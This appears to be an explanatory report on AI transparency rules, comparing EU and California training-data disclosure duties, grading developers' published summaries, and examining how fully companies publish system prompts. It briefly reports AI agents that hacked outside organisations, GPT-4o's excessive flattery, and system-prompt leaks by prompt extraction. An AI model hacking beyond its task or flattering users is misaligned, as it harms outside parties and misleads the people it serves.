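| Scope | General-purpose models above 10²³ FLOPs | Generative AI of any size, if available to Californians |
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each type | Number of data points, exact or as a range |
| Public datasets | Name and link for large ones | Sources or owners |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of data | Yes or no, and sources or owners |
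| Crawled websites | Top 10% of domains, fewer for small companies | No list of domains |
| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether any of the data is protected |
| Personal data | Whether the developer trained on user data, and from which products | Whether the data include personal information |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it, if on the market | Yes or no |
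| Base model | Name | No requirement |
| Cleaning | Measures against illegal content | Any processing, and its purpose |
| Older models | By 2 August 2027 | By 1 January 2026, if released since 2022 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

Parker, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, points out that AB 2013 does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism. Anyone who wanted to enforce it would have to use another law. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that xAI still considered the law burdensome enough to challenge in court and is appealing a March 2026 ruling.

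Orr's more basic objection to both laws is that a list of what is in a dataset doesn't explain why the developer included it, and people need the reasons to contest the choice. California's law comes closer to meeting this objection because it requires developers to explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned them. But the law doesn't define "high-level", so a developer could try to cover both points in a sentence.

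### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield, a Dublin start-up with twenty employees, trains a text model with 7 billion parameters from scratch. The training data is 3 trillion tokens from a licensed newspaper archive, two public datasets and Larkfield's own crawl of 3,000 domains. Larkfield wants to release the model in the EU and California.

The same rule of thumb as for Kimi K2.5 shows whether the EU duty applies:

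6 × 7 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²³

The model is just over the threshold. With 5 billion parameters, its training compute would have been 9 × 10²² FLOP and Larkfield would probably not have needed an EU summary, though AB 2013 would still have applied.

The two public datasets together contain 2,760 billion tokens, so the 3% threshold is about 83 billion. One, a cleaned selection of pages from Common Crawl, is far above the threshold. The other, a collection of court judgments with 60 billion tokens, is below it, so Larkfield can describe it without naming it.

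Larkfield's crawl covers 3,000 domains. 5% of that is 150, which is lower than 1,000, so Larkfield lists 150 domains. A large company with the same crawl would list 300.

| Source | Tokens | EU summary | California documentation |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Public web dataset | 2,700 billion | Name and link | Source or owner |
| Public court judgments | 60 billion | General description | Source or owner |
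| Licensed newspaper archive | 40 billion | "Yes" to licensed data; "text" | Source or owner; "yes" to licensed data |
| Crawl of 3,000 domains | 200 billion | 150 domains; crawler's name, purpose and behaviour; dates; kinds of site | Source in general terms; dates |

In the EU summary, Larkfield also ticks the middle size range for text, describes the languages, states that it used no user data or synthetic data, and explains how it handled opt-outs and illegal content. It posts the summary on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. For California, it gives the number of data points, perhaps as "2 to 4 trillion tokens", and the dates it first used each dataset. It states that some of the data is under copyright, and checks the archive and the crawl against the state's definition of personal information. It also describes how it cleaned the data and any data it used for testing.

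The 150 domain names cover part of a crawl that supplied only 7% of the tokens, while a single link points to the public dataset that supplied 90%. The link may still be more useful to a rightsholder, because anyone can download and search that dataset, but only Larkfield can search the crawl. The owner of a local news site among the other 2,850 domains would have to ask the company whether the site was used, and might not get an answer.

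The newspaper archive is harder to describe. The EU form lets Larkfield leave the newspaper's name out of its summary, but the first topic California requires it to cover is the "sources or owners" of the datasets. On a strict reading, Larkfield has to name the newspaper in its California disclosure, which people in Europe can also read. Larkfield would probably write "a news publisher" and rely on the words "high-level" in the California law, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

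### Was the template watered down?

Open Future, a European think tank, had worked with the Mozilla Foundation on a more detailed template than the Commission's official one. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso credited the Commission with adopting the two groups' data categories and their proposal to cover every training stage. But she wrote that much of the detail "has been watered down", and blamed strong industry lobbying. The groups had wanted much more information about licensed data. They had also wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the Commission settled for ranges.

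Warso's most specific complaint concerns the list of domains. Her groups had proposed listing the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of data, with weights. The official form has one rule for all types together and requires the list to be "representative" across them, without specifying how to compare a photograph with a page of text. If a developer ranks domains by file size, a photo library can easily keep newspapers off the list. If it ranks them by number of files, the newspapers may rank higher. Larkfield avoids this problem because it collects only text, but developers of models that also handle images and video can choose the measure that reveals least.

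She also expected developers to use boilerplate in the general descriptions of processing. A developer could technically comply by writing that it had used appropriate state-of-the-art filters. The fields on illegal content seem to allow this, since the Commission expressly excused developers from revealing details of their internal practices.

The Commission had explained its reasoning in the notice six days before Warso's article. Recital 107 of the AI Act, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the law, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed" and takes account of trade secrets. The Commission concluded that a list of individual works would go beyond a summary. It decided to require specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and to protect information about how developers select and mix their data. The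 required detail therefore varies by source. Naming public datasets reveals little, and licensed data needs little disclosure because the rightsholders already know about the use from their contracts.

This answer is reasonable for a newspaper that signed a licence, but weaker for a freelance photographer whose pictures the newspaper included in the deal. It also doesn't help deployers and researchers, whom the notice lists among the people the summary should serve, because they can't judge the diversity of an archive they know nothing about. The same recital gives "large private or public databases" as examples of what a summary might list, but the template lets a developer leave a private database unnamed if the public does not know about it.

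The case for protecting the exact mix of training data is stronger than the case for protecting the total amount, because a competitor could copy the mix. The total reveals much less. Kimi K2.5's total is public, and a rival probably could not use it to reconstruct Moonshot's data mix. The Commission could probably have required totals with little harm to trade secrets.

Warso also objected to the two extra years for older models, fearing that developers would present new models as updates to old ones to get the extra time. The extension matters less now than in 2025 because the leading developers have since replaced their main models, but until August 2027 developers will still be tempted to call a new model an update.

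### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce the EU duty during its first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million. A fine that large would ruin a company of Larkfield's size. *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), notes that fines on smaller companies take proportionality into account.

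The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used any particular work. It also has few people for deeper checks, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can easily find a missing summary or an empty field, but a false answer in a complete form is much harder to find, and the developer's employees may be the people most likely to expose one. The Commission has set up a tool through which they can report violations securely (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It also opened a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. The public complaint tool covers providers of AI systems, but it is unclear whether a rightsholder can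 use it to report a missing summary for a model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who acts as EU representative for AI developers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office now expects developers to have checked whether the rules apply to them, prepared their documents and, if necessary, appointed a representative.

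Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the questions went to developers who had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Many had previously provided only sketchy information or none. She did not name the companies. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and failing to answer that one can lead to a fine.

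Some of the leading developers also received questions about security and safety, and most of the public follow-up has been about those questions. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quoted Virkkunen on 1 September as writing that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and the changes they had made in response, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

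The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups urged the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that it had not yet taken those steps with any developer. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves. They gave compute use and evaluation results as examples and did not mention training data.

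## Judging the training data summaries that developers have published

Most of the large American developers had published an EU training data summary for at least one model by August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to fine them. Few of these summaries give a rightsholder much to act on. The best evidence for this is *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), in which Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz scored the first five summaries they could find. Blankvoort and Pandit belong to the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which still grades summaries as they appear. Gahntz leads AI policy at the Mozilla Foundation, which had proposed a more detailed template than the one the Commission adopted. The graders clearly want developers to disclose more, so it helps to know how the grades work before relying on them.

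### From 242 questions to a grade

The researchers broke the EU template into individual pieces of information and wrote 242 questions about them. For example, the field for the developer's name and contact details became four questions, one of which is whether the contact address is more specific than the company's general one. Each question counts towards one of two scores. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score measures whether the intended readers can access and understand it.

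A grader gives each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, then multiplies the mark by a weight from 1 to 25. The researchers chose the weights based on how much they thought a missing answer would matter. The date a model entered the EU market has a weight of 1, while each question about the list of crawled domains has a weight of 25. Questions that don't apply to a model are excluded from the total, so a developer that ran no crawler isn't marked down for leaving the crawler fields empty.

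Take the usefulness score for crawled data in the summary for Bielik v3, a Polish model that the SpeakLeash project built on a Mistral model. Six questions count towards it, and these marks would produce the published score:

| Question | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Can a non-expert understand what the crawlers were for? | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Can a non-expert understand how they behaved? | 10 | 1 | 10 |
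| Is the description of the crawled content relevant? | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| Is the list of domains easy to access? | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the list of domains easy to read? | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Are the additional comments relevant? | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 103 | | 53 |

The score is 53 / 103 = 51.46%. Half marks on both questions about the list would have raised it to 76%.

In the paper, the next step is to average the scores, first within each dimension (clarity, completeness and so on) and then across dimensions and sections. The published results instead follow the rule in the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, which is to add up all the points and divide the total by the maximum. The choice can change a grade. Bielik's section scores for usefulness average 83.5%, which would earn a B+, but its published score is 71.1%, a C+. Adding up points gives more influence to sections with many heavily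 weighted questions, such as the one on crawled data. An A+ requires 95%, an A 90%, a B+ 80%, a B 75%, a C+ 60%, a C 50%, a D+ 40% and a D 25%.

### The first five summaries

For months after the duty to publish a training data summary began in August 2025, the largest developers offered only a few lines about the data in their model documentation. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprinted the passages for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3 in full. OpenAI's single sentence attributed the data to the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. All three companies had expressly accepted the duty by signing the EU's code of practice. Open Future suspected that they were delaying until enforcement began.

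In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that month that they were working to understand the requirements. Mistral did not reply. The researchers did find four summaries from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
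|---|---|---:|---:|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The Swiss team filled in every field for Apertus and marked those that did not apply. The researchers recommended its summary as an example for other developers. Hugging Face left out the field that names commercially available models used to make synthetic data, and put the information under another heading. SpeakLeash lost points because it referred readers to research papers for details of its public datasets, which the form should contain.

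Microsoft's document was a file called "data_summary_card.md" in the Phi-4 repository. It resembled the EU template but was not labeled as the legal summary and had no section on user data. In answer to a question about training on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document deserved its F for usefulness, but this doesn't show that Microsoft broke the law, because the company released Phi-4 in December 2024 and so has until August 2027 to publish a summary.

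*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) argues that if small teams could complete the form, well-funded companies should be able to as well. That is fair about the effort required, but none of the four small developers had user data to describe, and only Bielik had crawled data of its own. Because of that crawled data, Bielik had the lowest usefulness score of the four. A company that has run a crawler for years and trains on its customers' conversations has far more to disclose, and more to lose by disclosing it.

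### Counts since August 2026

Several summaries appeared just before the AI Office could start enforcement on 2 August. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July. The GPT-5.2 summary is marked as the first version, but OpenAI had released the model the previous December and should have published a summary the same day. OpenAI was on time with GPT-6 Astra, whose summary is dated the day before the model's release.

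On 7 August the lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. Most earned about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. (The lab's published scale has no C-, so it probably meant a D+.) The lab concluded that most developers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. It found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

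The lab's *Discovered Public Summaries* later listed 44 documents, and its latest count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80. The additions include summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The lab lists none from Alibaba or Moonshot, so customers of Cursor's Composer 2 still have no summary of the data behind Kimi K2.5. The total also makes progress look faster than it has been. Twelve of the 16 documents awaiting a grade are Microsoft's, and several describe old models, such as Phi-1 from 2023, whose deadline is still months away.

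Of the 64 graded summaries, 46 received a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 received a D+ or worse for usefulness. Only 13 received a B+ or better for transparency. Most of those 13 come from small European developers, such as Pleias in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Google made 14 of them, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. The count is preliminary, and some developers may think an existing document covers their model. For instance, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. If all three are versions of one model, the law may not require three summaries. IBM has four models on the list even though it lets auditors examine its training data, which suggests that a missing summary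 is a poor measure of a company's overall openness.

The lab may have missed some documents. The AI Act requires developers to publish the summary alongside the model, but OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, and the lab found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. Maynard, who compared several summaries independently, complained that "There is no registry" and that companies published the same template in different formats. Hugging Face put its summary in an interactive web page, and Maynard had to extract the completed form from the page's source code. A public register with one link for each model would solve most of this problem cheaply.

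The Commission's formal requests about copyright in August concerned missing forms and unanswered questions, so a company that had published a summary with little detail might not have received one. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

### What five large developers disclose

The section scores in the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* show where the leading developers lose marks. Each cell gives the transparency score, then the usefulness score, in per cent:

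| Summary | Overall | Public datasets | Crawled data | User data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 66 / 47 | 46 / 7 | 73 / 24 | 74 / 50 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 57 / 48 | 36 / 44 | 68 / 24 | 45 / 50 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 60 / 53 | 6 / 0 | 61 / 39 | 45 / 50 |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 54 / 58 | 47 / 44 | 40 / 39 | 72 / 50 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 57 / 51 | 7 / 0 | 62 / 39 | 100 / 100 |

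**Crawled domains.** In August the lab reported that no developer had provided the required list of top domains. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the field for domain names contains only categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". Google (2026) describes the sources for Gemini 3 Pro as public websites "across educational, government, legal, and research sectors". A newspaper or an illustrator can't tell from either description whether the company crawled their site. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found nothing about crawled domains in Anthropic's summary that would help confirm or refute the claim.

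Some developers have since done better. Adobe's summary for Firefly and Nvidia's for its Nemotron 3 models now score 100% for the usefulness of their crawled data sections, so both almost certainly include a usable list of domains. Nvidia's example makes it harder to argue that a large company cannot provide one. Open Future predicted that the leading developers' lists would be nearly identical, because they all train on whatever they can get from the public web. Nobody can test this prediction until OpenAI, Google and the others publish their lists.

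**Crawler names.** OpenAI calls its crawler GPTBot, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) names ClaudeBot. The lab found in August that Mistral still did not identify its crawler. Google lists search indexing, "other product specific crawls" and analysis together as its crawlers' purposes, which doesn't help a publisher who wants to appear in search results but stay out of training data.

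Anthropic also hedges more in the legal form than elsewhere. In the summary, it commits to respecting robots.txt instructions "where appropriate", but in a general notice about model training it states without that qualification that ClaudeBot respects them. A publisher would want to know when Anthropic considers it inappropriate to follow those instructions.

The template requires developers to give the months in which they collected the data. Google instead gave Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cut-off, January 2025, and added that it might update its models later. A site owner who began blocking Google's crawlers in 2023 can't tell from this whether Google had already collected the site.

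**Dataset versions.** Most developers that use Common Crawl don't specify which snapshots they used, according to the lab. The archive adds new snapshots regularly, and a page can be in one and absent from the next. A rightsholder who knew the snapshot dates could search those snapshots for a particular page. OpenAI writes only that the data for GPT-6 Astra "includes text from Common Crawl", without giving a version or link.

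OpenAI's list of large public datasets looks incomplete in another way. The European Commission told rightsholders to expect "a list of all large publicly available datasets". OpenAI ticked text, images, video and audio as types of public data it had used, but it names only Common Crawl, which it cites only for text. If none of its public image datasets exceeded the 3% threshold for naming, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, since 33 datasets at 3% each would supply only 99% of the images. The same applies to audio and video. This is possible, but it would be surprising for all three.

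Google and xAI do even worse in this section, scoring 6% and 7% for transparency and 0% for usefulness. Anthropic and Mistral scored 44% for usefulness, which is what a developer gets if it describes its smaller datasets readably but provides no links to the large ones.

**User data.** OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on people's interactions with the model, and "Yes" when asked whether it had used interactions with its other products, giving ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, as examples. Both answers can be accurate, because nobody outside OpenAI had used GPT-6 Astra before its release, while millions of people had used ChatGPT with earlier models. But a reader who stopped at the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI does not train on conversations with its chatbot.

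The description is less definite than the "Yes". According to it, "OpenAI may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra", depending on users' settings. By then, the company had finished collecting the data and knew whether it had used them. Answers about illegal content often use the same wording. OpenAI's measures "may include automated filtering", and the lab found similar phrases in Microsoft's summaries. From these answers, a reader learns only that a developer might have removed certain material from a particular model's training data. For Grok, xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

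xAI has full marks for user data, because it completed the fields clearly. The score doesn't measure how much of its users' data the company took.

OpenAI also changed the form. The template has two boxes, yes and no, for whether a developer has signed commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders. OpenAI added and ticked a third, "Other (see below)", explaining that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to archives. News publishers have sold archives to OpenAI, which suggests that the answer should have been yes.

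Google published a single summary for a whole family of models, even though the lab thinks Google trained them in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral publish a separate summary for each model or small group of models, and the lab found important differences between them. But separate summaries don't guarantee new information. In every section, Anthropic's summaries for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 scored the same as each other, as did OpenAI's for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also says that its GPT-6 Astra summary applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". That will stay true only if OpenAI updates the summary whenever a later release is trained on new data.

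### OpenAI's and xAI's disclosures in California

California's law has produced even less detail. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI describes the data for all its systems together. The company divides the data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. These are much the same groups as in the GPT-5 sentence that Open Future criticised in 2025. xAI also uses broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on a particular drawing might find a type of source and some dates to investigate, but couldn't look up the drawing itself.

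The California disclosure is still useful for checking the European one. In California, OpenAI stated that it began collecting data around 2018. In the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, it dated its crawling "Approximately March 2013 – May 2026". Neither document explains the difference. The EU field covers crawling by the developer or on its behalf, and OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so the 2013 date probably belongs to material that someone else collected and OpenAI acquired later, which it should have described elsewhere on the form.

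### What a high grade measures

The graders can't check a summary against the training data, so they assume that an answer is accurate unless something in the summary, such as a contradiction, suggests otherwise. In the section on crawled data, questions about accuracy account for 106 of the 463 points available for transparency. A developer that invented a plausible crawler and a plausible list of websites would receive most or all of those points. Maynard makes the same point about the template, in which nothing outside the developer confirms that a "no" is true.

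The method also sets few requirements for developers that train only on licensed data. Bria AI trained its image model Bria 3.2 this way, and its summary earned a B+ and an A in January. Questions about licensed data are worth 8 points, compared with 566 for crawled data, because the template requires little information about licensed data. Bria's high grade is correct under the rules, but the company could earn it without naming any suppliers.

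Some of the weights are debatable. The list of domains accounts for nearly half the usefulness points for crawled data but only 50 of the 463 transparency points, so OpenAI could score 73% for the transparency of a section in which it named no websites. The graders also reward disclosures that the law does not require. They count the template's optional fields, and 40 points depend on listing extra domains and the addresses of individual works. A developer could lose those points and still comply fully. A low grade is therefore a reason for the AI Office to look more closely at a summary, but it can't establish a breach by itself.

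The researchers also haven't measured how closely two graders would agree. One researcher scored each of the first five summaries and another checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. Independent scoring would be a better test, because a checker who sees the first grader's scores may tend to accept them. The lab's current transparency score for Apertus is 90%, down from 92.9% in January and at the cut-off for an A. A difference of a few points between OpenAI and Google therefore means little, but the gap in usefulness scores between the Apertus summary (97%) and GPT-6 Astra's (47%) is too large to be explained by differences in grading.

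### Why the data are there

Orr wants developers to give their reasons for including the data, and would not be satisfied by better answers to all 242 questions. In one of Orr's examples, outsiders don't know how the leading developers' web crawlers choose which pages to collect first or how they discover new ones. Earlier research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites belonging to institutions. Suppose a model can provide little information about a community whose websites are small and recent. A list of domains might show that those sites are missing, but not whether a filter removed them or the crawler never reached them, so the community would not know what to ask the developer to change.

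Orr adds that developers make these decisions in a messy, improvised way and later document them as a tidy sequence of steps. Readers then can't see that the developers might have chosen differently. Adding more detail to the same kind of document would not fix this.

The EU template, which protects selection methods as trade secrets, discourages developers from giving such reasons. The scoring method follows the template, so developers would lose marks for explaining their choices in two of the answers. In one, worth 10 points, they must describe the types of content without describing "the goals for which the content is included". In the other, worth 15, their answer about illegal content must leave out how they select data to improve the model.

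Orr's argument is most persuasive about bias and representation. It matters less to a novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book, since she can object to the use whatever the developer's reason. A developer's reasons are also harder to verify than the contents of its training data. A website owner can compare a published list of domains with their server logs, which record visits from GPTBot or ClaudeBot. Someone would probably need a developer's internal records, or help from a member of its staff, to show that its stated reason for a filter was false.

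## Publishing the system prompt and keeping it current

A company can publish a system prompt in full, which no leading developer could easily do with its training data. Anthropic's core prompt for Claude Fable 5.2 is about as long as a magazine article, and readers need no technical training to follow it. Readers can also check parts of a published prompt against the model's behaviour. The prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Willison sent the same request to the model, which recognised Sonic, declined to draw him and offered a skateboarding axolotl, almost exactly as in the example. The model had evidently received that passage. But this test can't show that the model received nothing else, and the main weakness of published prompts is the text that companies leave out.

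### What system prompts contain

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts in July 2025. Only 32 came from official sources, mainly Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI. The rest came from popular collections on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 1,107 of those were instructions for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a single purpose. The researchers coded 41 prompts by hand, used a language model to look for themes in the full set, and grouped the results into seven topics:

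- the model's role and identity, such as a writing tutor
- its capabilities and areas of expertise
- communication style and structure
- compliance, safety and security
- deployment and operation, such as the date and the available tools
- values and principles, such as objectivity
- response quality

Custom GPTs make up 85% of the collection, so it is poor evidence of how a large company divides its prompt among these topics. The list is more useful as a checklist. For example, a chatbot that can search the web must have some instructions about deployment and operation, so if its published prompt has none, the company has left something out.

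Prompts have also grown longer. The nine Anthropic prompts in the collection averaged 11,714 characters, and the published prompt for Fable 5.2 is nearly three times that length.

### Choosing the text to publish

Most of what Anthropic posts is general rules of behaviour, which are the easiest part to publish. It does not publish its search instructions, though rules for particular tools can matter just as much to a user. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares leaked copies of the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to make one search tool call for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, it removed the numbers and told Claude to make as many calls as it needs "and no more". A researcher who relies on Claude to find every recent trial of a CCR8 drug would want to know about that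 change.

Memory rules determine which facts about a user the product keeps between conversations. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) summarise them for users: topics such as health or beliefs stay out of memory unless the user changes a setting. The leaked rules that Breunig compared are much more specific about money. Claude should not store a person's salary, savings balance or debts, but it can store their rent, mortgage payments and bank's name. Memory is on by default for individual subscribers, and someone deciding whether to leave it on would learn more from the leaked rules than from the summary.

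A prompt can also supply facts. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks to comply with US export controls. Claude Opus 5 could not have learned about the suspension in training, so Anthropic described it in the model's system prompt. Willison (2026) reposted the passage, which also instructs Claude to confirm the suspension and describe the controls fairly without offering personal opinions. Anthropic was involved, so it helps that readers can check how it told Claude to describe what happened.

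Software can add instructions after a conversation has begun. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, lets a user set a goal and then keeps working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. According to Willison, this feature consists largely of two prompt files that the software inserts at the end of a turn. Someone who read only the opening prompt would not know why Codex kept working.

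The company must also decide which products' system prompts to publish. Customers who use a model through an API write their own system prompt and may assume that it is the only one. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 gave the current date through OpenAI's API although he had not supplied it, so OpenAI was adding some text. Another user recovered what looked like the rest of that text, including a default setting of 3 out of 10 for the detail of the answers. Willison could not confirm the full text but thought it was probably accurate. A customer who found GPT-5's answers too short could have spent days rewriting their own prompt without knowing about this setting.

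### Prompts and behaviour specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long public documents about how the companies want their models to behave. They mainly guide training, and a model does not normally receive the full document at the start of a conversation. A change to either document therefore usually reaches users only after more training, unlike an edit to a system prompt.

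The Model Spec sets out what OpenAI calls a chain of command. It includes rules that no deployer or user can override and defaults that a deployer can change. A careful reader can infer which instructions ChatGPT should refuse, but the document doesn't show what instructions OpenAI actually gives ChatGPT.

Specifications describe how a company wants its model to behave, while system prompts often show where training fell short. In Fable 5.1's prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig calls this a hot fix and suspects that the habit was hard to train out or that Anthropic noticed it too late. OpenAI instructs GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless the user's question clearly calls for it, presumably for a similar reason.

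Other fixes are more serious. A new line in the system prompt for Fable 5.1 forbids Claude to tell people that self-harm works or helps, even if they say so themselves. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains for this, and thinks it added the reminder because training a model to please its users can work against that training. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to quickly reduce the model's excessive flattery. Someone who had read only OpenAI's specification would not have known about the flattery or the edit.

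### Who publishes what

Anthropic has published the core system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, but it does not publish those for Claude Code, its coding agent, or Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. OpenAI and Google publish the instructions for their coding agents, which are open source, but keep their chatbots' prompts private.

| Company | Chatbot prompt | Coding agent |
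|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core prompt published for each model | Claude Code: not published |
| OpenAI | Not published | Codex: published |
| Google | Not published | Gemini CLI: published |
| xAI | On GitHub, but apparently out of date | Grok Build: source code published |

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also found no published prompts for the main models of Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. It credited xAI with regularly releasing the prompts for several Grok products, including text that xAI adds to API requests. In that respect, xAI disclosed more than Anthropic.

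In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish its chatbot's prompts. xAI had not withdrawn its prompts, but it had stopped updating them. In September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself there, showed updates that month to three other projects, but the last change to the prompts was dated 18 November 2025. Grok's prompts probably changed during those ten months, since the company had previously edited one of them three times in a week, and a reader could easily mistake the old text for the current one.

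OpenAI sometimes describes a prompt without publishing it. When it introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it said the feature ran on instructions written with teachers to encourage participation and manage how much a student has to take in at once. Willison obtained what he believed was the prompt. It includes instructions not to answer homework questions for the student, and to assume that a student who doesn't give a grade level is about fifteen or sixteen. Parents and teachers would probably care more about these rules than about OpenAI's description.

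### The Fable 5.2 comparison

Anthropic published a system prompt for Claude Fable 5.2 when it released the model in November 2026. Within hours, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted a much longer text as the complete version. The published prompt has 31,881 characters and the leaked text 953,659, according to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). The published share is therefore:

31,881 / 953,659 ≈ 3.3%

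凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) compared a published system prompt of about 27,000 characters with a leaked one of about 275,000. The published prompt was therefore about a tenth as long as the leaked one, a lower share than for the previous version.

| Model | Published characters | Leaked characters | Published share | Tools in the leak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | about 27,000 | about 275,000 | 10% | 46 |
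| Fable 5.2 | 31,881 | 953,659 | 3.3% | 128 |

Anthropic's published prompt grew by almost a fifth, while the leaked text more than tripled. In the leaked text for Fable 5.2, tool definitions take up about 330,000 characters. Another 428,000 are for 44 skills, which are instructions for particular jobs such as booking a restaurant by phone or editing a spreadsheet. The remaining text, roughly 196,000 characters, covers behaviour, memory and safety. The published prompt is about 16% as long as that remaining text.

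Even 16% may be unfair to Anthropic, because the two texts may belong to different products. Pliny reportedly got the leaked text from Claude Code, and Anthropic's published prompt is for its chat apps. But the skills include restaurant bookings and prescription refills, which seem more suited to a general assistant than a coding tool, so it is unclear which product the text came from.

A leak can also contain errors, because a model may garble or invent parts of its instructions, and whoever compiles the text may combine pieces from several sessions. Breunig's leaked copy for Fable 5.1 includes the sentence about "genuinely" and "honestly" in the same words as Anthropic's published version, which is some evidence that leaks of Claude's prompts are broadly accurate. But a forger could have copied that sentence from Anthropic's website, so the match proves little about the unpublished parts.

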